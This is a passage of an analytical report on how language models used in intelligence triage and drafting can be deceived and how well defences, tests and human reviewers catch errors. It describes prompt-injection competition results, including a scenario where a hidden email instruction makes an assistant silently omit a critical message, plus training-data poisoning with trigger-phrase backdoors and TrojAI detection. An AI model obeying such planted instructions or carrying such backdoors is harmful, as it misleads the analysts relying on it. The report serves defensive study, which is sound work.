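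An adversary can't publish pages on a classified network, but it can still generate many reports of the same claim. If it knows which telephones the agency is tapping, it can have twenty officers mention the May move on those lines, much as Fortitude's radio operators produced traffic for an army group that hardly existed.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is more direct. The adversary hides an instruction in a document that the agency will collect and feed to the model. Stolen emails, captured hard drives and web pages are the obvious places to hide one, because their text enters the system word for word. The clerk's spoken reports are safer from injection because a case officer writes them up in his own words, but his write-up will still include any lies the clerk tells him.

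*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with prize money. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025, in 41 scenarios that involved using software tools, writing code or operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model did something harmful and left no sign of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

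One scenario closely resembled intelligence triage. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing obviously wrong with the summary. In an intelligence agency, the missing message could be the report that the missile unit's move is a feint.

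The conditions favoured the attackers. Unlike a typical outsider, they could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen. The models have also changed since then. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organiser, Gray Swan, kept rerunning the competition through August 2026.

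Even a low success rate per attempt leaves a risk, because at 0.5% an attacker can expect one success in every 200 tries, and those tries don't have to be on the agency's system. If the tools on secret networks are mostly copies of commercial ones, as a former official told CNN, an adversary can practise on the commercial version and plant only what works. That would give the adversary some of the feedback that the British got from codebreaking. The commercial version wouldn't match the agency's system exactly, but the attacks may still work on both, because some of the competition's attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

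### Poisoned training data and document stores

An adversary can also try to tamper with a model before the agency buys it, by planting documents in its training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many planted documents this might take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were intended to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a particular trigger phrase, which in this case was meant to make the model write gibberish.

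Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. In this experiment, the result depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share, which would make larger models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which included more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

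Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

These results don't show that 250 documents could make a leading model give false answers. Gibberish is a crude effect, and training a model to give false answers on only one subject might take many more documents. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and in a related experiment more training on clean data gradually weakened them. The largest of the 72 models was also much smaller than today's leading ones.

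The fine-tuning result may matter more to intelligence agencies, given the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data. An adversary can add text to such a training set without breaking into a secret network, because the agency collects the adversary's text itself. Curveball alone accounted for about 100 reports. A double agent would still find it hard to plant an exact trigger phrase through a case officer who rewrites what he says, but the writer of an intercepted email would not have that problem.

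Some evidence suggests that propaganda has reached public training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use to train models. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The lab could not test whether models had absorbed these pages, because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text only up to December 2023.

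DFRLab did find that this model could recite, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But the archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, and the model could not reproduce any that the lab tried, so a page can evidently be in the archive without being retained by the model. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily assert its claims. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is therefore stronger than its evidence supports.

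Developers can filter some of this out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains and other known sources of disinformation from the training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes only the sites that developers have listed. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding new domains and that its stories also appear at their original sources.

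Poisoning a document store takes less effort, because the planted text only has to be retrieved once, for the right question. In work presented in 2025, Wei Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question in a store of millions of texts. The models, which are now old, gave the researchers' chosen answer about 90% of the time.

### Defences and their limits

Signed provenance would stop some forgeries. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. If the case officer, the translator and the summarising software each signed their own version, a reviewer could see at which step "may move" became "will move". An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls for agencies to log both such changes and the data's origin.

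But a signature shows who signed a message, not whether the message is true. Garbo could have validly signed every message he sent. The case officer's signature on the clerk's reports would show that the officer wrote them, but not who controls the clerk. Foreign ministries don't sign papers to help spies verify stolen copies, so much of what an agency collects would have no useful signature. A stolen signing key would be worse than having no signature, because it would make a forgery look verified.

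The usual defence against prompt injection is to separate instructions from evidence. The simplest versions mark retrieved text as data and tell or train the model not to obey it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

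A stricter approach limits what the model can do after it reads a suspicious document. In a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted text but cannot change the plan. The system completed 77% of test tasks, compared with 84% without the protection. An agency could reasonably accept that loss to stop instructions in a stolen email from making the system delete files or send them elsewhere.

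It would help less with triage, because a document's content is supposed to affect how the system handles it. "This is urgent" might be an attempt to manipulate the ranking, or it might be the most important fact in the message. Even a system that never follows instructions in a document has to treat some documents as accurate, and it can choose the wrong ones.

Integrity labels can keep a doubtful web page from passing as a trusted report, but somebody has to assign them first. A successful double agent has an excellent record, so the agency would probably label his reports as trusted. Because of that label, a system that favours trusted material would rank his lies higher.

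Cross-checking between collection methods is the best defence against a controlled source, because the adversary then also has to falsify what satellites and intercepts pick up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the clerk is controlled and a 5% chance that the ministry has staged what a satellite photographs. If those risks are independent and both sources are otherwise perfect, their agreement raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 96%. If the ministry would stage the scene only as part of the same deception that uses the clerk, the probability rises to only 83%, the same as with the photograph alone.

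A language model can easily list which methods support a claim, but it can't tell from the reports whether they are all part of one plan. The system can also undermine the check on its own if it reads the clerk's report before describing the photograph, because it may then mistake ordinary roadworks for preparations for a move. An agency can prevent this by having the photograph interpreted separately before comparing it with the clerk's report.

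The most valuable cross-check is one that the adversary doesn't know about and so hasn't prepared for. Agencies keep those sources in the tightest compartments, which the analyst's system may not be able to search. Some deceptions also involve no false information. The ministry could actually move the missile unit to the coast in May, in full view of the satellites, to draw attention away from somewhere else. The clerk, the photograph and the intercept would all be accurate about the move, but the analyst could still misjudge its purpose.

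## Can anyone measure how often the system is wrong?

An agency can measure some of an AI system's errors fairly well by checking whether citations support their sentences, as the published tests did, and by inserting test reports and counting how many the system ranks too low. But it can't directly measure how often real deceptions get through, because it doesn't know which ones succeeded. Any figure for that relies on a stand-in for the truth, so its accuracy depends on how closely the stand-in matches the truth.

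### Why ordinary testing falls short

The developer of a spam filter collects a few thousand emails, has people mark which ones are spam, runs the filter and counts how often it disagrees with them. People can mark spam quickly, and they are mostly right.

Nobody can mark the clerk's report this way. The agency has to wait until May to see whether the missile unit moves. If it doesn't, the clerk may have lied, or the ministry may have changed its plans after he saw them. Other questions stay open for decades, such as which side Ashraf Marwan worked for.

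A successful deception also makes the records wrong. The Germans considered Garbo one of their best agents, though he worked for the British, so a program that trusted him would have scored very well when tested against their files in May 1944.

If analysts read only the reports the system promotes, the agency can't tell how many relevant ones it missed. Suppose analysts open the 1,000 reports that the system ranks highest out of 10,000, and find 900 of them relevant. The agency then knows that 90% of the promoted reports were relevant, but not how many of the 9,000 unopened reports were. Retraining the system on the analysts' verdicts makes it better at recognising the kinds of report it already promotes, but those verdicts provide no information about the kinds it discards.

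Adversaries also react to the filter. Suppose it catches 99% of crude forgeries but only 50% of genuine reports in which someone has altered a detail. If an adversary sends four forgeries for every altered report, the filter catches 89% of the total. Once the adversary works out which lies are having an effect, it can stop sending forgeries, and the catch rate drops to 50% without any change to the software.

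### A good detector can still be mostly wrong

Even with perfect labels to test against, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends heavily on how many reports are planted. Suppose an adversary has planted 50 of 10,000 incoming reports, and a detector catches 90% of the plants and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine reports. It catches 45 plants, misses five, and flags about 498 of the 9,950 genuine reports. Of its roughly 543 alarms, only about 8% are correct.

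The detector classifies 95% of all the reports correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.5% of them correctly.

The same detector looks very different when the number of plants changes:

| Planted reports among 10,000 | Plants caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 900 | 810 | 455 | 64% |
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
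| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

A supplier who tests on a collection where half the reports are planted can truthfully advertise the 95%. The agency can't tell which row applies to its own reports, and counting alarms won't help much. It should expect about 543 alarms with 50 plants and about 500 with none. But if the detector's false alarm rate were 5.4% instead of 5%, it would raise about 540 alarms with no plants.

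There is at least one public estimate of how much bad material such a collection contains. A July 2026 review by Palmieri and colleagues cites a study of 1.96 million tweets from 48 online communities of open-source investigators and threat analysts, which classed about 9% of the tweets as misinformation. This matches the second row of the table. The figure is an unreliable guide to secret reporting, though, because the tweets centred on the war in Ukraine and misinformation includes honest mistakes as well as planted falsehoods.

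### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the agency wants to be 95% confident that its system misses fewer than 1% of planted reports. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the system would catch all of 300 planted reports with a probability of 0.99 to the power 300, or just under 5%. So the tester needs about 300 planted reports and no misses. If the system misses one, the test has to grow to 473 reports, and if it misses two, to 628.

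A good system can easily fail this test. One that misses only 0.5% of planted items, half the permitted rate, has about a 22% chance of catching all 300.

The calculation also assumes that each plant is a separate test. If a team writes ten lies and rewords each one thirty times, it has 300 reports but perhaps only ten separate tests. If the system catches all ten, the team can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 26%.

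Above all, the result holds only for deceptions like the ones the testers planted. The tool that Janku and colleagues built was much worse at spotting altered reports than invented ones. If they had tested only one kind, that result could have been taken as the overall miss rate. An agency can calculate how many deceptive reports to plant, but no formula can establish whether they resemble what a foreign service will send next year.

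### Scoring a system against the tradecraft standards

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask how anyone can verify that a language model meets ICD 203's requirements of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. They do not answer the question, but they note that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources.

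Analysts can detect some of the system's errors without knowing the truth. An analyst could ask the system the same yes-or-no question 20 times with the same documents. If it answers yes 14 times and no six times, at least six answers are wrong, whichever answer is correct. She could also change "May" to "June" in every report about the missile unit and check that the draft changes to match. Or she could remove the only report that the ministry has cancelled the move. If the draft stays the same, the system was probably ignoring that report. These tests take little effort and work on secret documents, but a system that gives the same wrong answer 20 times will pass the first one.

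*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turned the nine tradecraft standards into a checklist called MAST, which scores a system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. The paper applied MAST to three existing tools, using earlier published experience with them, and called the examples notional. A program that matches chat messages to moving objects in video got a 0 for analysing alternatives. It got a 3 for accuracy because, according to the paper, users could visually verify the timing, likelihood and accuracy of its output. A larger analysis platform scored 25 out of a possible 27.

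The scorecard could help a buyer, because the 0 shows that the first tool won't suggest a second interpretation. But the 3 for accuracy is not an error rate, and a manager who sees only the total might easily mistake the total for an error rate.

In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested whether a higher score on the MAST scorecard goes with better work. They built two tools, each with one version designed to score high and another designed to score low. The high versions gave users more information, such as the AI's confidence or the full original documents.

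One tool compared faces for airport security. The researchers recruited 152 screening officers, excluded six for slow and inaccurate answers, and had the rest judge 80 pairs of photographs. The AI was right about 95% of the time on easy pairs and about 60% on hard ones. The other tool summarised documents for 25 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security, 23 of whom finished. The analysts had an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in an invented city, using documents that included false leads, and write a 250-word report. Four researchers rated each report against the known solution.

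Users gave the high versions clearly better scores, including for accuracy, but their own results hardly differed:

| Measure | High-scoring version | Low-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Face tool: total scorecard rating, out of 36 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Face tool: share of correct decisions | 77% | 75% |
| Document tool: total scorecard rating, out of 36 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Document tool: rating of the analysts' reports | 2.82 | 3.33 |

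(The ratings are out of 36 because this version of the scorecard scores each standard from 1 to 4.) Neither difference in performance was statistically significant. With only 23 analysts, the second experiment could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. But the face experiment was much larger, and its better-looking version gained at most a couple of percentage points while officers took two seconds longer per decision. Salehi and colleagues conclude that the scorecard can help designers build systems that people trust, but warn that higher ratings may not mean better performance. For an agency worried about automation bias, a feature that raises trust but not accuracy may do more harm than good.

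### IARPA's tests of models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger testing effort. TrojAI was an IARPA programme that started in 2020 to find trojans, which are backdoors that an attacker can hide in a model. The testers, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them, so they knew which models had trojans. Research teams sent their detectors to a NIST server, which ran them offline on models the teams had never seen.

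False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model that always mistakes one road sign for another behaves much like a model with a trojan. Models also developed "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, and their tests of them were small. Fewer than 200 of the 19,264 models were large language models, and one round had only 12 in its test set. If six of those 12 contained trojans and a detector found all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at the same 95% confidence. The even split between clean and trojaned models also matches the top row of the table of alarms. An agency that buys a handful of models from large companies presumably faces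 a much lower share of trojans, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

TrojAI tested models, not the documents they read. A newer IARPA programme comes closer to the problem of deceptive reports. IARPA's *BENGAL* page describes it as a two-year effort beginning in 2026, with five main research teams and Los Alamos National Laboratory as a testing partner. One strand deals with false output and another with users who piece together secrets from harmless facts. A third deals with poisoned sources and includes ways to infer a source's intentions and to extract reliable information from biased or incomplete material.

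IARPA says that intelligence applications must be "free of erroneous outputs". In its slides for prospective bidders, IARPA (2023) had a much less demanding aim, which was to let agencies "work resiliently with imperfect models". The older aim is more realistic and easier to test, because testers can measure how much damage an error does but can never show that there are no errors. The programme page lists no results yet.

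### What the July 2026 review found

The review by Palmieri and colleagues covers AI for open-source intelligence, where testing should be easiest because nothing is secret. Their standard, "verified intelligence production", requires that every claim trace to a source, that confidence levels be calibrated (claims rated 80% likely prove true about 80% of the time), that disagreements between sources be visible, and that an analyst check for errors and hostile content. None of the 74 studies reviewed showed a system meeting that standard in full, mostly because many never tested for it.

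More than 20 of the studies named invented content as a concern, but the only rate measured for an intelligence system was 4%, using a private, curated document store. That system also failed to complete 11% of its tasks. The studies of AI agents all assumed that the material the agents read was not deceptive.

The review also compares two cybersecurity tests with seemingly contradictory results. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91%, against an average of 72% for 30 human experts. CyberThreat-Eval, which followed the real work of threat analysts, had models sort 488 articles by relevance, search more deeply through 55 web pages and draft a report for experts to judge. The models sorted adequately but got worse at each later stage, and none wrote acceptable reports on complex questions about who was behind an attack. An agency that chose a system on its multiple-choice score would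 learn very little about the quality of its reports. The sorting result is encouraging for triage, but the models judged only whether published articles were relevant, not whether someone had written them to deceive.

The review also has weaknesses. The researchers picked its 74 studies by hand, so another team might choose a different set. Fourteen are about unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery, and only 48 received the full analysis. The review also treats an earlier system by Palmieri as the central paper in the field. Most of the studies date from 2023 to 2025, and today's leading models are considerably more capable. CyberThreat-Eval's data and code are public, so an agency or a university could rerun the test on current models without building a new one.

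### Old cases and what the model remembers

Declassified cases with known outcomes are the most realistic substitute for the truth. The documents are genuine, and in many of them an adversary was trying to deceive the reader. But governments release files selectively, and famous failures get the most attention. A published collection on the 1973 war contains the warnings that historians found important but leaves out most of the dull reports that surrounded them, so Siman-Tov's papers are far easier to find there than they would have been in the week he wrote them.

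A language model's training data also includes the outcomes of past crises. If a tester gives a model the reports available on October 5, 1973, the model may predict war because it was trained on dozens of histories of the war that began the next day. Researchers call this contamination. The model's score would then partly measure its memory and would not show how it would handle a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

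Changing the names and dates in a historical case helps a little, but a model might still recognise two allied countries that attack a third on a religious holiday after one of them has staged an exercise. The tester can ask the model to name each case and drop any that it identifies, although a model may still be influenced by a case it can't name. Cases from after the end of the model's training data are safer, but there are fewer of them and many have no clear outcome yet. Invented cases also lose their value once they are public. The invented city in the experiment with Homeland Security analysts comes from a 2011 research contest, so a model tested on it today may have been trained on text about the solution.

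The agencies have an advantage here because they hold unpublished closed cases, which a commercial model is very unlikely to have seen. They would lose this advantage if the Pentagon trained models on classified data without first setting some cases aside, as NIST did with its test models.

### Planted reports

Testers know that a planted report is false because they wrote it. Some airport X-ray machines test screeners the same way, by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. In an intelligence agency, a small team could write a false report about the missile unit, feed it into the live system and record whether the system flags it, how high it ranks and whether it ends up in a draft.

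Planting test reports measures the miss rate in real working conditions, which testing on old cases can't do. But if one team writes all 300 reports, a detector may learn to recognise the team's style instead of deception. Someone could also mistake a planted report for real intelligence and act on it. The false claim about the Chinese ship nearly led to an armed boarding, and a convincing test report about a nuclear cargo could do the same. Somebody therefore has to track every planted report and withdraw it, along with any summary based on it, before it reaches a decision-maker. Testing on a copy of the system would be safer, but analysts who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

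### Audits of what nobody read

Only an audit of discarded reports can find the genuine ones that triage should have kept. Suppose the system discards 9,000 reports, nine of which it should have kept. If auditors read 300 of the discards at random, they have only about a 26% chance of finding even one of the nine. If they find none, they can say with 95% confidence that the system should have kept less than 1% of the discards, but 1% of 9,000 is 90 reports. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine, they would have to read about 2,550 reports, which is much of the work triage was supposed to save.

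Auditors could use their time better by reading more of the reports ranked just below the cutoff. They would still need some from the very bottom, because a report the system has badly misclassified may end up there. Waiting would also help. In March a report about roadworks on the coast looks trivial, but by June the auditors know whether the missile unit used the road. A delayed audit comes too late to help the analyst who needed the report in March, but it gives a much more accurate error rate.

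### Parallel human teams

An agency could also give the same reports to a human team that can't see the system's ranking. Suppose the system picks 50 important reports and the team picks 40, with 30 on both lists. The team found 30 of the system's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the important reports, its 40 would imply a total of about 67. The two lists together contain 60, so about seven important reports would be on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

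The estimate is too low if the people and the machine tend to miss the same things, which is likely when both have learned from the same past reporting. In 1973, a human team that believed in the conceptzia would have agreed with a machine trained on its assessments, and the agreement would have looked like accuracy. Using a parallel team also means paying for the work twice, so an agency could probably afford one for only a few weeks a year. But unlike the other methods, it directly compares the system with the people it is supposed to help or replace.

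An agency that could use only two of these methods should probably choose planted reports, which show whether the system accepts known kinds of deception, and delayed audits, which show whether it misses true reports. Neither method will reveal a new kind of deception while everyone still believes it.

### Taking unclassified results onto a secret network

Almost all the published figures come from public documents, and the figures for secret ones may be very different. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of news articles but 10% of intercepts, because it misreads unfamiliar abbreviations and code words. In the example with 50 plants, it would raise 995 false alarms instead of 498, and only 4% of its alarms would be correct.

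Permissions make testing harder still. If an agency has twelve compartments and each analyst may or may not have access to each one, there are 4,096 possible combinations. Because retrieval depends on access, a test by someone with access to all twelve doesn't measure the error rate for an analyst with access to three. The agency could at least test the most common combinations.

A test with 300 planted items is also valid only for one version of a model with one document store and one set of instructions. Changing any of these requires a new test. Every classified system that the Pentagon moved off Anthropic's models would have needed one.

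A bad result in an unclassified test is more informative than a good one when the model itself caused the failure. A good result shows only that the system can handle easier material. But if a model treats a claim as true because several public web pages repeat it, there is little reason to expect it to do better when agents' reports repeat a claim. Failures caused by dead links or paywalls are less informative, because they may disappear on a closed network.

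Copying the test's method would be safer than carrying over its results. In TrojAI, teams submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on its own data and never showed the teams the answers. An agency could similarly run a supplier's system on closed cases and planted reports inside its own network, without showing the supplier any secrets. The people who built the test would still need access to every compartment it covered.

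## Does review by an analyst catch the errors?

An analyst who reviews an AI draft will catch some of its errors, mainly those she can find by comparing a sentence with the report it cites. She is much less likely to notice that the system omitted a report. She will also catch fewer errors if she is short of time or if the system is usually right. Human review therefore can't make a product safe by itself, though officials such as the NSA's deputy director offer it as the safeguard. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that relying on a "human-in-the-loop", a person placed in the process to control the machine, creates a false sense of security.

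### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI system drafts the sentence "The missile unit will probably move to the coast in May", and an analyst has to approve it. She needs the underlying reports, time to read them, enough expertise to judge them, and the authority to reject the draft.

The analyst can check little more than the draft's wording if the draft is all she has. If she also has the cited reports, she can check whether each one predicts a move in May. To learn that another report says the ministry has cancelled the move, she also needs the reports that the system retrieved but didn't cite, and a way to search for those it never retrieved. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) offers some evidence that this kind of background helps. In its experiments, people who received contextual information about their task were better at recognising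 when their AI partner was wrong, without much extra work. But they were judging a machine's recommendations, not checking a written draft against its sources.

Knowing which explanations the author considered and rejected would also help the reviewer. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished product usually omits this information, and suggests that AI tools could record it. Such a log would be useful, but a model's account of why it rejected an explanation is itself generated text, so the reviewer would have to check that too.

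Expertise matters because a wrong answer can look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the subject. A specialist might know, for example, that the missile unit's launchers are too heavy for the coast road. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) warns that spotting an irrelevant answer depends on the analyst knowing more about the subject than the model does, which isn't always the case.

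The CIA officers who doubted Curveball had expertise and some of the facts, but they couldn't stop his claims from reaching the Security Council. A reviewer who is legally responsible for a product but has no power to delay it is in much the same position.

### How many claims people can check in a day

Suppose an agency's AI system drafts 2,000 claims a day, and a reviewer needs three minutes to open the cited report, find the passage and compare it with the claim. Checking one day's claims would take 100 hours, or 12.5 eight-hour shifts.

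If the agency has only four reviewers, they can spend three minutes on each of 640 claims and leave the rest unreviewed, or spend 58 seconds on every claim. In the second case, the agency could truthfully say that an analyst had reviewed everything.

Suppose also that 40 of the 2,000 claims are wrong, and that a three-minute check catches 80% of the errors. Thirteen reviewers who checked every claim would catch 32 errors and miss eight. Four who checked 640 claims at random would catch about ten and miss about 30. They would do better to start with the claims that support the most important judgments.

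Three minutes is also too short to answer the hardest questions, such as whether an allied service has been talking to the same clerk. If 100 of the claims need half an hour each, the total rises to 145 hours, or about 18 shifts. Hughes and colleagues warn that manually corroborating AI output could cancel out the time saved.

Editors don't usually check every claim in a human draft carefully, but the author has normally read the report she cites. When a model writes the draft, the reviewer may be the first person to read that report, so a quick review can leave the draft without that safeguard.

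### What experiments on automation bias found

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

In one of the largest experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 members of the public, rather than analysts, in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to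 rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make some analysts too trusting of it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Again, the participants were not intelligence analysts. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9%. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

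This is encouraging, although the two groups took the test three years apart and the study can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%). This distinction made little difference to the public. Telling trained reviewers how well an agency has tested its system may therefore help them decide when to trust it.

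Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. The cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, though some may have been confident in their first answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much. Relying too little can be just as harmful. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

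The West Point experiment could not test errors of omission, because people could change an answer only after receiving advice. In triage, these errors matter most, because the analyst sees no alert when the system ranks a report too low.

Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from an AI's errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%. Unlike the cadets, the radiologists did not have to commit to an answer before they saw the suggestion.

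A more accurate system can also make its reviewers less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the example with 40 wrong claims, if reviewers come to trust the system and catch only 30% of the errors instead of 80%, they will miss 28 instead of eight. A system with five times as many errors, whose reviewers still caught 80%, would let 40 through, so the better system's advantage would shrink from 32 errors to 12.

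### Whether explanations and citations help

Having the AI explain its advice can make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people who saw explanations sometimes deferred to the AI instead of evaluating its advice.

In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

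Another 2025 study, by Yifan Ding and colleagues, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but people who checked them trusted the answers less. Together, the two studies suggest that citations help people who open them, while people who don't open them still find them reassuring. Neither study tested intelligence analysts. Salehi and colleagues did, in a small test of a document summariser, and found that the version that gave analysts more information didn't lead to better reports.

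Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's mistake easy to see. For an intelligence draft, a link to the exact sentence in the clerk's report would probably be more useful than a paragraph on why the model rated the report as relevant.

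### Two views from the CIA's journal

Debora Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) explains why fluent output is hard to review. Pfaff teaches at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers. She argues that coherent explanations, confident language and structured arguments can create an "illusion of understanding". In a human author, these qualities usually indicate knowledge of the subject, because it is hard to explain something clearly without understanding it. A language model can produce them even when it is wrong, so a reviewer can no longer rely on them. Pfaff warns that an analyst under time pressure may accept the text uncritically.

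She also argues that AI shapes how analysts frame a problem before there is a draft to review. If an analyst asks when the missile unit will move, the model may discuss April, May and June without considering that the unit may stay where it is. Every citation in the answer could be correct, so a reviewer who only checked claims one by one could miss the omission. The reviewer would also have to question the assumption that the unit will move.

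Pfaff recommends that products separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts used. She also proposes protecting dissent, using several models alongside human judgment, training analysts in AI's limits, and keeping audit logs so that reviewers can trace mistakes. Disclosing the prompts seems especially useful, since a reviewer could then see whether the wording favoured one answer.

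Pfaff's article makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment. One of her supporting points is that a language model, if asked, will respond that it cannot generate new knowledge. This point is weak because a model's description of itself is no more reliable than its other output, but her practical advice doesn't depend on it.

In Martin's view, policymakers delegate their sensing and sense-making to analysts, so an analyst who lets an AI read the reports is delegating part of the job again. Policymakers have reason to trust an analyst's judgment partly because they assume the analyst has read the evidence. If the analyst has read only the AI's summary, that assumption is false, and policymakers can't tell from the signature on the product.

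### What British officials wanted to know

Hughes and colleagues studied how agencies should tell decision-makers about the use of AI. They work with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and did the research for GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the government. They interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about a threat to an election.

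The senior officials examined the AI findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. Some asked how the model had been trained and tested, but others couldn't follow the discussion. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

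Most participants in the research thought a finished product usually needed to say only that analysts had used AI. The analyst would be responsible for taking the system's error rates into account. One participant argued that a report "has gone wrong" if it demands "any skill and interpretation" from its reader. Too much detail about a tool might also lead readers to give the tool too much weight. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a plain main text, with technical information available on request and short expert briefings before important decisions.

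They also suggest that analysts reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single confidence rating. This would be easy to read, but it could hide the difference between accuracy and consistency, which matters because a model can be consistently wrong. The rating would also be no more reliable than the tests behind it. Hughes and colleagues excluded adversarial attacks from their study, so the officials who took part never had to consider whether an enemy had written what the AI read.

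A policymaker can do little with a statement that AI was used unless it says what the AI did. "AI translated two of the reports" and "AI chose which 50 of 10,000 reports the analyst read" raise different questions, and either sentence is short enough for the main text.

### The case for letting AI challenge the analyst

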